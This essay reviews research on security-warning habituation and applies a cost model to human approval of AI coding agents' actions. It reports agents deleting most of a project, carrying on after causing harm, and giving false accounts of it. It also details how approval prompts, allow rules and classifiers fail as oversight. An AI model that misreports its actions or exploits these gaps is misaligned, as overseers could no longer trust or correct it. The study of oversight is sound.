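People refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected and 12.2% of those they had. Cao and colleagues still found a strong link between expectation and refusal after accounting for differences between users, apps and kinds of permission. However, they asked about expectations after people had answered the prompt, so some may have called a request unexpected to justify refusing it. To avoid this problem, they also asked people at installation which permissions they thought the app would need. By this measure the gap was smaller, as people refused 14.2% of unexpected requests and 10.2% of expected ones.

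People refused requests more often when they had not predicted them at the time they installed the app. This difference would not appear if everyone pressed "allow" by reflex, which suggests that at least some people read permission prompts. A minority who read carefully may have produced most of the difference, and many others may not have read the prompts at all.

Explanations appeared to matter as well. When an app had displayed its own message explaining why it wanted a permission, people refused 7.1% of requests, compared with 15.4% when it had not. (The overall rate is higher than both, probably because it includes changes people made in the settings menu, 40% of which were refusals.)

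This comparison has a serious flaw because it omits some refusals of explained requests. An app's explanation often came with a "Not now" button, and if the user pressed it, the app might never trigger Android's own prompt. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals among the English-language messages but left them out of the main figures because only 15% of apps gave explanations. This comparison, however, depends on those apps. Adding the 540 refusals to the 1,804 explained requests that reached a decision would raise the refusal rate to about 28%. That figure is rough, since the two counts may not match perfectly, but it is enough to put the benefit of explanations in doubt.

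Even if explanations make people more willing to allow requests, they may not improve people's decisions, because a false explanation could reduce refusals as much as a true one. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect.

The refusal rates of 16% and 16.7% are far below the 60% that Wijesekera and colleagues recorded when refusals had no effect. Some of the difference is probably because people who want a feature have to grant the permissions it needs. Wijesekera and colleagues also asked about many uses that happened out of sight, while a real first-use prompt normally comes from the app the person is using.

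Neither field study can show what share of harmful requests people refused, because the researchers did not know which requests, if any, were harmful. People who refused one request in six might have stopped every malicious app or none. A refusal could also be a mistake that only disabled a useful feature.

The studies are also a poor test of fatigue, because ask-on-first-use produces few prompts. Bonné and colleagues recorded about 17 decisions per person in six weeks, and Cao and colleagues recorded about 21 in 30 days. Both rates are below one a day, whereas someone using a coding agent can face more than that in a single task. People may well pay attention to rare prompts but stop reading them when they arrive every few minutes.

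### Chrome's quieter requests

In Chrome, websites often ask to send notifications that most people do not want. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) found in *"Shhh...be quiet!"* that notification requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. Users allowed only 10% of them on desktop and 21% on Android.

Frequent prompts do not always lead people to press "allow". A user who refuses a website's notifications loses almost nothing, since the page works just as well without them, and a user can also ignore the prompt and keep reading. When people stop paying attention, they are likely to do whatever gets them back to their task soonest, which in Chrome is seldom pressing "allow".

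In February 2020, Chrome introduced a quieter version of the request to send notifications. On desktop computers, it replaced the pop-up with a small icon in the address bar that users could click to allow notifications. Chrome turned this on automatically for people who repeatedly refused requests and for websites whose requests most people refused.

Bilogrevic and colleagues compared two versions of Chrome's permission prompt, one quieter than the other, in an experiment covering more than 40 million users and 100 million prompts. The quieter version cut unnecessary actions on the prompts by up to 30%, and the share of requests that people allowed fell by less than 5%. Chrome could therefore interrupt people less without losing many of the permissions they wanted to give.

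The experiment measured interruptions and choices, so it could not show whether people examined the remaining prompts more carefully. The researchers also did not know which requests were harmful, and a website whose requests most people refuse may only be annoying. The design works only if "no" is an acceptable answer while the user is busy. That is true of a news site asking to send notifications, but a map app needs the user's location before it can give directions from there.

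## Experiments on repeated security warnings

Researchers can measure a catch rate in experiments with planted warnings, which they could not do in the field studies of Android and Chrome. They can also measure attention directly, which helps to distinguish people who have stopped looking at the warnings from people who look and continue anyway.

### How researchers measure habituation

Early studies mostly inferred habituation from people's behaviour or their explanations of it. In 2012, for example, Krol and colleagues found that 81% of laboratory participants ignored a download warning. Of those, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings, according to a review in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018). But people may not know why they ignored a warning, and frequent exposure is a convenient excuse.

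Brain imaging does not depend on people's explanations. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. When someone sees the same picture again, the brain areas that process it respond less. Eye tracking shows that people's eyes also rest on fewer points in a picture they have seen before, even if they don't notice that they recognise it.

These methods measure attention, but a person who barely glances at a familiar warning can still answer it correctly. To measure behaviour, researchers show people a series of harmless messages, then change the text or insert a dangerous request and count how many people respond correctly.

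Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. They also found that a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance between showings, held people's attention better than a fixed one, both in a brain scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements. Studies at the time lasted a single session, so they could not show whether attention recovered overnight or whether the novelty of the changing warnings wore off.

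### A working week in the scanner

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements once a day, at the same time of day, for five days. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, for three seconds each time, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half appeared in four versions, which used a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling animation or a zoom. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from general tiredness.

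People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per picture on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Within a day, people looked at about 0.31 fewer points each time a fixed warning reappeared, and about 0.20 fewer when the warning's appearance varied. Variation therefore slowed this decline by roughly a third but did not stop it.

Attention partly recovered overnight. On average, people looked at 0.37 more points at a warning's first showing in the morning than at its last showing the day before. Brain activity also recovered on most days, but not significantly on the fifth. Recovery was no better for varied warnings than for fixed ones.

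In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) showed participants in a scanner 160 warnings a day for five days. Participants saw far more warnings than most people do and had nothing to lose by ignoring them, but their responses declined in the same pattern as in shorter experiments. The researchers concluded that single-session studies were a valid substitute for longer ones.

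### Three weeks of permission warnings

The more important experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* took place on students' own Android phones. The researchers built an app store and told the students that it was independent. On each of 15 weekdays, the students chose three apps from a list of ten, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions that the app supposedly requested.

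Some lists included one of four permissions that the students had been told never to accept: charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data. Everyone had to pass a quiz on these four before starting, so misunderstanding them probably doesn't explain later mistakes. The researchers also warned that students who reviewed too many dangerous apps might not get their course credit.

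The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 contained a dangerous permission. Because Vance and colleagues knew which ones these were, they could measure the catch rate as it changed over time:

| Warning design | Students | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% |
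| Changing appearance | 47 | 87% | 76% |

The changing warnings came in 16 versions, half of them animated, and the researchers rotated the set every four days to keep the warnings novel. After three weeks, the share of dangerous requests caught was 21 percentage points higher among students who saw these warnings than among the other students.

The fall from 87% to 55% is striking because the task was easy. About one warning in three was dangerous, the students knew what to look for, and refusing an app only meant choosing another from the list. They also saw fewer than five warnings a day, which is within the range of ordinary phone use.

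Habituation may not explain the whole fall. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may have stopped believing the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that neither group suffered any consequences, and the group with changing warnings still did much better. This is a good argument that habituation caused part of the decline. However, the catch rate also fell by 11 points in the group with changing warnings, which could reflect habituation, the lack of consequences or boredom with the study.

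Students' odds of refusing a dangerous request were about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day, although the result only just reached statistical significance. As in the scanner experiment, recovery was no stronger for warnings whose design changed.

### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

A person may be habituated to a warning they have never seen before if it looks like something they dismiss all day. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, they had to press "continue" to dismiss a small box that reported their score.

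One of four fake Firefox browser messages then appeared in place of a score box. Half the participants saw it after their first picture, before any score boxes. The others saw it after their fifteenth picture, having already dismissed 14 score boxes. Two of the messages, a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension, looked much like the score box. The other two, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs that can carry malware), looked quite different.

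The researchers' statistical model implies that about 25% of people allowed the location request when it came first, compared with about 46% after 14 score boxes. For the extension request, the figures were about 25% and 39%. The score boxes had no significant effect on how many people accepted the other two messages. People answered the location request about 1.1 seconds faster after the score boxes.

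General tiredness could have produced the same speed-up, so a fifth group saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to the duck at about the same speed whether it came early or late, which counts against tiredness as the cause. The researchers acknowledge that participants might still have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

The evidence that resemblance caused the difference is weaker. The four messages differed in what they asked as well as how they looked, and very few people agreed to save the program even when that message came first. The estimates for the dissimilar messages were also imprecise, and people responded somewhat faster to the program message after the score boxes. A better test would show the same request in two designs.

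If the finding holds, agent approval prompts are in a bad position, because dangerous and harmless requests may appear in the same box.

### Forcing people to look

Another approach is to block the "yes" button until people have dealt with the important text. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several such designs. One delayed the button while a yellow highlight moved towards the text. Another made people swipe the mouse across the text, and the most demanding made them retype it. For comparison, they also tested a purely visual design, with yellow text on a black background.

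In the first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games saw what looked like a Windows installation box. The box listed the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. The table gives the share who did not install the software.

| Design | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | 39% | 37% |
| Yellow on black | 61% | 35% |
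| Swipe | 64% | 44% |
| Retype | 68% | 40% |

With the ordinary dialog box, people refused software from the fake publisher 39% of the time, hardly more often than software from the real one, so they showed almost no ability to tell the two apart. Having people retype the publisher's name raised refusals of the fake to 68%, with little change in refusals of genuine software. The improvement from swiping alone was not statistically significant.

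People who paid attention did not always refuse. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could later pick the fake name from a list. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the mistake often said their antivirus software made them feel safe.

Requiring effort can also make people refuse harmless requests. In a smaller experiment, the box showed a request for access either to a website cookie or to every file on the computer. Retyping raised the refusal rate for access to every file from 49% to 93%, but it also raised the rate for the harmless cookie from 43% to 77%, apparently because some people wanted to avoid typing.

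### Does forced attention survive repetition?

These participants saw the box only once. To test the effect of repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people dismiss as many boxes as they could in five minutes. For the first half of that time, the highlighted field contained only a count of the boxes dismissed so far, and "yes" was the only possible answer. Then the field changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early."

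Only 14% of people with the ordinary box pressed "no" the first time this message appeared. Yellow text on black had looked promising when people first saw it, but it did no better here, at 15%. The figure was 58% with swiping and 73% with retyping.

People with the ordinary box had seen more repetitions because they could click through faster. But when the researchers limited another group to 22 boxes, only 13% of them noticed the change. A more serious problem is that people who found swiping or typing annoying had more reason to try "no" as soon as it became available, which may have made swiping and typing look more effective than they were.

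Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated the experiment with different amounts of exposure. With the ordinary box, the share of people who responded to the change fell by two-thirds between the least and the most repetition. The share did not fall with the two designs that made people interact with the text. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran part of the experiment using the same software. The table compares the shares of people who pressed "no" at the first opportunity.

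| Harmless boxes seen first | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the replication, swiping still worked better than the ordinary box, but unlike in 2014, its benefit shrank with repetition. The share of participants who noticed the change fell from 55% to 37% within 20 boxes. The 2014 result therefore looks too optimistic, at least for swiping. Busse and colleagues did not retest typing.

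The added time is easier to establish. In the 2013 experiment, people took about a minute to complete their first retyping box and 37 seconds for their first swipe. With practice, the times fell to about 16 and 5 seconds, compared with 1 second for the ordinary box. At those practiced speeds, retyping would add about 25 minutes over 100 prompts, and swiping about 7. In both the 2014 experiment and the replication, swiping still added about 2.7 seconds per box after 20 boxes.

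*Look Before You Authorize* (Javed and Shehab, 2017) proposed a version that requires no swiping or typing. The decision buttons stay disabled until an eye tracker detects that the user has looked at the app's permissions. This could save effort, but users may look at a permission without understanding it, just as some users typed a fake publisher's name and still accepted the software.

### Giving people something to lose

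Wrong answers in these experiments had no real cost, so Busse and colleagues ran another version with 1,236 people in which mistakes could cost money. Participants were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted an unknown message. (The researchers offered everyone the full bonus afterwards.)

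The smaller bonus reduced the rate of wrong answers by 12 percentage points compared with no bonus, and the larger one reduced it by 14. People who lost more money at their first mistake were slightly more careful afterwards. Even small stakes can thus improve attention, which suggests that experiments without stakes may exaggerate carelessness. A developer working on a real database could lose much more than 50 cents, but the loss is less certain and may not become apparent until later.

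With the ordinary box, people who began with 20 harmless messages had a mistake rate 16 percentage points higher than those who began with one. Swiping made no significant difference after one message but reduced the mistake rate by about 18 points after 20. However, the people who began with 20 messages also saw dangerous ones less often later on, so the experiment did not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of danger being rare, and agent users probably face both conditions.

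### When people heed warnings

In browser records from the same period, people heeded warnings much more often. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (sites that trick people into revealing passwords or other information) and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot establish a trustworthy encrypted connection to a site.

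Chrome's SSL warning was the exception, as people continued past it 70.2% of the time, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). Akhawe and Felt suggested that people were either ignoring valid warnings or tired of seeing so many invalid ones.

These warnings were more like approval prompts than notifications, because they stopped the page from loading until the user chose what to do. Three differences from the laboratory boxes probably help explain why people heeded them so often.

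Malware and phishing warnings are rare for most people, so each is more likely to surprise them. These warnings are also usually accurate, because browsers show them for sites already identified as dangerous. An SSL warning, however, may only mean that a site's owner let a certificate expire, so someone who continues past one on a familiar site may be making a reasonable choice. Chrome's 70.2% clickthrough rate for SSL warnings therefore doesn't measure how often people let attacks through.

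Finally, the safe choice was easy, because someone who leaves a suspicious page can usually find another, whereas refusing an agent's command holds up the work. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning so that its appearance promoted the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. However, a browser can recommend leaving only because it has evidence that the site may be unsafe, and an approval prompt that recommended "no" for every command would be useless.

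Akhawe and Felt did not vary rarity, accuracy or the default, so we cannot tell from their records how much each one mattered. People's existing opinions of a site may matter too. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users continued past about a fifth of malware warnings, and that users' browsing history affected whether they heeded a warning.

### How large and lasting the effects are

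Frequency has the strongest experimental support. In experiments in both 2014 and 2019, people randomly assigned to see more harmless boxes were less likely to notice the change than those assigned to see fewer. The evidence on resemblance is promising but comes mainly from one experiment that did not fully isolate its effect. The browser records fit the theory about accuracy, but none of these experiments compared reliable warnings with unreliable ones while keeping everything else the same.

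There is good experimental evidence that requiring effort affects how people respond to warnings. A little effort spent on the important text can make people notice it, but a lot of effort can make them refuse harmless requests or, presumably, look for a way to turn the prompts off. The forced-attention experiments lasted only minutes, so they do not show whether people would tolerate swiping or typing for weeks.

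Changing a warning's appearance has the best evidence of a lasting benefit, but that evidence covers only three weeks and fewer than five warnings a day. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model of their field experiment, the odds of refusing a dangerous request halved after about 26 warnings with the fixed design and about 58 with the changing one. The students took more than two weeks to see 58 warnings and had nights and weekends to recover, whereas a developer who approves every command could see that many in a day.

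## A cost model of approval and its predictions for agents

People can decide not to read a warning, because reading takes time and seldom changes what they do. The habituation experiments treat inattention as involuntary, but research on the economics of security offers a way to work out when choosing not to read makes sense.

### When reading a request pays

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) compares the effort of following security advice with the harm it prevents. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours repairing the damage. Averaged over all users, the loss is just under one second per person per day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow each day takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

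Phishing was rarer still, and about 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, checking web addresses for a minute a day would take users 164 times as much time as they lost to phishing.

Herley concluded that advice is worth following only if it costs less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the size of the harm. Applied to an approval prompt, this means that reading pays when

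*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *d* is the chance that reading reveals the harm, *L* is the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of reading. (In the earlier formula for the approval rate, *c* stood for the catch rate.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, reading a request takes 10 seconds, and reading reveals the harm half the time. Reading is then worth the time only if the loss from a harmful request exceeds 10 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. A developer who can restore a project in a minute has no reason to read the requests, but one working on a live customer database probably does.

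The loss in this rule is the average over harmful requests. Herley objected that security experts tend to quote the worst case, whereas users care about what usually happens. He knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. If *p* is close to zero for these warnings, even a very large loss may not make reading them worthwhile.

Who bears the loss also matters. Herley noted that banks reimbursed most victims of online fraud, which gave customers little reason to take precautions. Similarly, a developer who approves a harmful command may lose an afternoon while the employer's customers lose their data. Skipping the check can be sensible for the developer even when it is a bad decision overall.

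Users rarely know *p*, and they can't estimate it well from experience when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer has a 74% chance of seeing no harmful requests among the first 300. Many developers would then conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the prompts are pointless.

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested whether people weigh costs and risks this way. In the study, 150 people recruited online used a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. Participants saw their risk of losing the money to a simulated hacker (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much entering a code sent to their phone at each login would protect them. About half of their choices were the best ones financially, counting the value of their time, and they chose better when the risk was high.

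However, people also tended to stick with their first choice, and past behaviour explained more of the variation in decisions than the stated risk did. People therefore tend to follow the rule but do not reliably make the calculation. Agent users may follow it less closely, since nobody shows them *p* or *d*.

### A shared supply of attention

Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, also argued that each unnecessary interruption uses up attention that another system may need. The designer doesn't bear this loss, which makes it what economists call a negative externality, like pollution. One remedy Böhme and Grossklags discussed was a tax on the use of attention, which would give designers a reason to interrupt people less.

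Herley compared the problem to villagers letting too many animals graze on a common pasture. Each piece of security advice may be useful, but together they demand more effort than anyone can give. Herley (2016) added in *More is Not the Answer* that users have no spare effort for security designers to draw on, because advertisers and websites already compete for it.

Suppose a developer will spend 10 minutes a day reading approval prompts from an agent, at 10 seconds each, which is enough time for 60 prompts. If reading reveals half of harmful requests, the developer catches 50% of them on a day with 60 prompts. On a day with 300, the developer can read only a fifth of the prompts, and the catch rate falls to 10% if harmful requests are no more likely than others to be read. A second agent that adds 60 prompts would lower the catch rate further, even if every added prompt was reasonable.

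The Batman experiment by Vance and colleagues only partly supports this argument. If every interruption drew on a single supply of attention, the score boxes should have worsened responses to every later message, but they had a clear effect only on messages that resembled the boxes. A daily limit on the time people will spend reading is more plausible than a supply of attention that a few pop-ups can exhaust.

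### What a filter changes

A filter that lets safe requests run without asking the user can make the remaining prompts more worth reading. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of them harmful. The filter removes 95 of the 99 safe requests and passes the harmful one to the user 95% of the time. On average, the user sees 4 safe requests and 0.95 harmful ones, so the harmful share rises from 1% to 0.95 ÷ 4.95, or about 19%. With the same values of *c* and *d* as before, the loss needed to justify reading a prompt falls from about 33 minutes to under 2 minutes.

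The filter also makes mistakes, because 5% of harmful requests now run without anyone seeing them. Let *s* be the share of harmful requests that the filter passes on, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the shares of prompts that the user reads without and with the filter. The catch rate is *r*₀*d* without the filter and *sr*₁*d* with it. The filter therefore improves the catch rate only if

*s* × *r*₁ > *r*₀

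The developer with 300 prompts a day reads a fifth of them. The filter would leave about 15, few enough for the developer to read them all, and the catch rate would rise from 10% to 47.5%. Even a much worse filter would help, as long as it showed the developer more than a fifth of harmful requests and left few enough prompts to read.

Someone who already reads every prompt cannot gain in this way. For them, the filter lowers the catch rate from 50% to 47.5% but saves about 950 seconds of reading per 100 requests. The time saved outweighs the added harm unless the average harmful action does harm equivalent to more than about 10.6 hours of lost time.

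In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a similar trade-off with 125 agent actions. A filter sent the riskier ones to a reviewer and let the rest run. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed number of requests, then became less reliable with each additional request. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through, counting mistakes by both the filter and the reviewer.

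| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking for approval of every action was worse in each case, but Turan built this result into the simulation by assuming that reviewers tire. The size of the differences depends on an assumed fatigue curve, not on measurements of people. The mix of actions was also unusual, since Turan thought 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking. In ordinary use, a filter would have many more safe requests to remove.

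A filter could also make users less careful if they assume it has already done the checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that AI advice can make decisions worse when it arrives before a person investigates, because the person may then investigate less. A prompt that displays a reassuring risk score could likewise reduce *r*₁ when the user should be reading.

### Five predictions

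Together, the rule and the limited supply of attention imply five things about agent users.

1. Users will approve nearly every request. Since careful readers would do the same, this is only weak support for the model.

2. The catch rate will fall as the number of prompts rises. Extra harmless prompts reduce *p*, and they also use up reading time. An experiment could separate these causes by adding prompts while keeping the harmful share constant. The cost rule alone would then predict no change, while a limit on reading time would predict a fall.

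3. Users will grant more standing permissions as they gain experience. Each harmless request lowers their estimate of *p*, and someone who no longer reads the prompts gains nothing from seeing them. Even for a reader, returning to work after an interruption takes time. If that takes 20 seconds, the total cost of a prompt in the first illustration triples, and the prompt is worth having only if the loss exceeds about 17 hours.

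4. Users will look harder at rarer and weightier questions. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, heard that people checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well before. This fits the model, but it relies on people's descriptions of their own behaviour. A proper test would need high-stakes and low-stakes requests that were equally hard to understand.

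5. Expertise will give little protection. Experts may recognise more harmful commands, but only in the prompts they read. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first illustration lowers the break-even loss from 5.6 hours to 3.1, which changes the decision only when the loss lies between the two.

The prediction about expertise is the least certain. An expert who could also read the command in one second would break even at about 19 minutes, so expertise would matter a good deal for short commands. But some evidence suggests that knowledge is not enough. Kelley and Bertenthal (2016) studied logins to insecure websites and reached the conclusion in their title, *Attention and past behavior, not security knowledge, modulate users' decisions*. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who skimmed their agents' work and relied on test results instead of checking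 that the code was correct.

Habituation would produce several of the same results, so confirming these predictions would not show that users are weighing costs. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper's preferred explanation is habituation, on the grounds that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. That reasoning is doubtful, because under the cost model a reviewer with good evidence that *p* is lower should inspect less. A better test would be to tell reviewers that the stakes had risen and see whether they read closely again, as they should if they had been saving effort.

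### How agents differ from phones

The Android evidence could be misleading wherever an agent changes one of the quantities in the rule.

Because approval prompts come before the action, people should catch more harm with them than they would have with TaintDroid's notifications. But that timing is no reason to expect agent users to do better than people answering Android's permission requests, which also came before the data was released.

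An agent composes its actions on the spot, which should lower the catch rate. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an expert can inspect an Android app's code to check whether it needs its permissions, but an agent has no fixed program to inspect. Because its needs change with the task, the agent either asks more often or relies on broader standing permissions. The user does have the advantage of having just set the task. Wang and colleagues argue that some security decisions depend on context that only the user has. A user who asked for a code repair, for example, might notice that a request to open private email is out of place.

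Opaque commands should lower the catch rate even among people who read every word. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. They give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Android's permission requests at least named a kind of data. If people who read the requests caught only one harmful request in 20, the break-even loss in the first illustration would rise from 5.6 hours to about 56.

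Larger losses should instead make users more careful. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered from the damage, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report disasters than minor annoyances, so the typical loss is probably smaller than these cases suggest. But users have to recognise the danger first, and an opaque command may hide both the size of the loss and its cause.

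Professional users should do somewhat better than phone owners, because they can read many commands faster and understand more of them. That advantage will be small when a command hides its effects or when an employer bears the loss. Users' confidence is not a reliable sign of the advantage. Dissanayake and colleagues found in a programming experiment that participants were often confident while missing errors that caused no visible failure.

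Agents can also explain their requests, which could help users read them faster and spot harm more easily. But the explanation comes from the model whose judgement the user is supposed to check. In the reports studied by Zhong and colleagues that recorded how the agent reacted to harm it had caused, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account. An agent that does not recognise harm it has caused could hardly have warned the user about it.

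In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that showing an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also encourage overreliance. Explanations will therefore probably raise the approval rate whether or not they are true. They should raise the catch rate only when the agent describes the action accurately, which a hijacked agent can't be expected to do.

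## What usage records show about agent approvals

Claude Code users accept almost all permission prompts, as the cost model predicts. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August.

Refusals fell from seven in every 100 prompts to three, perhaps because of fatigue, or perhaps because newer models made fewer requests worth refusing. They fell even though standing permissions were spreading at the time, which should have raised the refusal rate by taking routine prompts out of the count. Anthropic has not explained how it calculated either figure, and it published the second while arguing that a classifier should replace most prompts.

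### What counts as a prompt

An approval rate also depends on which actions need approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode runs a built-in set of read-only commands without approval, but needs it to edit files, run tests or execute other commands. The 97% figure therefore excludes many of the agent's most harmless actions.

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can change and whether they can use the network, and asks for approval only when a command needs to go outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have prompted the user. They also report a 99.1% approval rate for an automatic reviewer that answers in the user's place.

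Approval rates for other agents are hard to find. GitHub (2026) lets Copilot users choose between default approvals and two settings that need less manual intervention, and Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a setting that sends most doubtful calls to a classifier. Neither page reports how often people choose each setting. A reporter tested default approvals in Microsoft's code editor for Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026). The agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including every time it rechecked a word count. Someone who faced 13 prompts per task and approved 97% of them would refuse about two prompts over five tasks.

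### People reject plans much more often

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate at which they refuse individual actions.

This fits the prediction that people pay more attention to rarer and more important questions, but plans also differ from commands in other ways. A plan is written in ordinary language, while Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not started carrying it out. And a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, but they seldom have a reason to prefer an alternative to `npm test`. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

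The high approval rate for commands does not seem to come from general satisfaction with the agent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. People who object this often are paying attention to the results, but they may find it easier to judge finished work than a command that is about to run.

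### Rules that stop the prompts

Many users have turned off some of the prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without approval. The company reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as Python or Node.

An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, and an agent can write one in seconds. A rule that allows all Python commands therefore permits nearly anything, including deleting files, reading passwords and sending data to a server. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one, and in the second, about half did.

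Outside evidence also suggests that developers set broad approval rules. UpGuard (2026), a security company, analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. The table shows some of the commands these files allowed without a prompt.

| Command | Share of files | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, and run any other command |
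| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files permanently |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download files or upload data |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send code to a shared repository |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

The entry for `find` is the most worrying, because many people probably don't know that this search tool has an option that runs other commands. Developers were using the rules to get rid of prompts, and only 1.1% of the files contained any rule that blocked a command.

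These developers had published a file that people normally keep private, so they may have been less careful than most. Each file also covers one project rather than one person, and someone with several projects is more likely to have a broad rule in at least one of them. This may help explain why Anthropic's figure for interpreters is higher. Claude Code's design is also partly responsible for broad rules. UpGuard notes that it offers to create a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, and the suggested rule may cover a command with any arguments.

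People who work on agents write such rules too. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex in "yolo" mode, which runs actions without asking. This fits the prediction that expertise gives little protection, although some of them may have been working where mistakes would do little harm.

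A permission can also remain in effect after the task it was granted for. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. If harmful actions were equally common in all sessions, users who reviewed every prompt in the other 75% without error would still miss a quarter of those actions.

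### Do experienced users watch instead?

The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. That growth is weak evidence about the effect of experience, because a rule stays in place until someone removes it, so the share can rise even if people write new rules no faster than before. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a better test because it compared Claude Code users by number of completed sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

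This supports the prediction that people grant more standing permissions with experience. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

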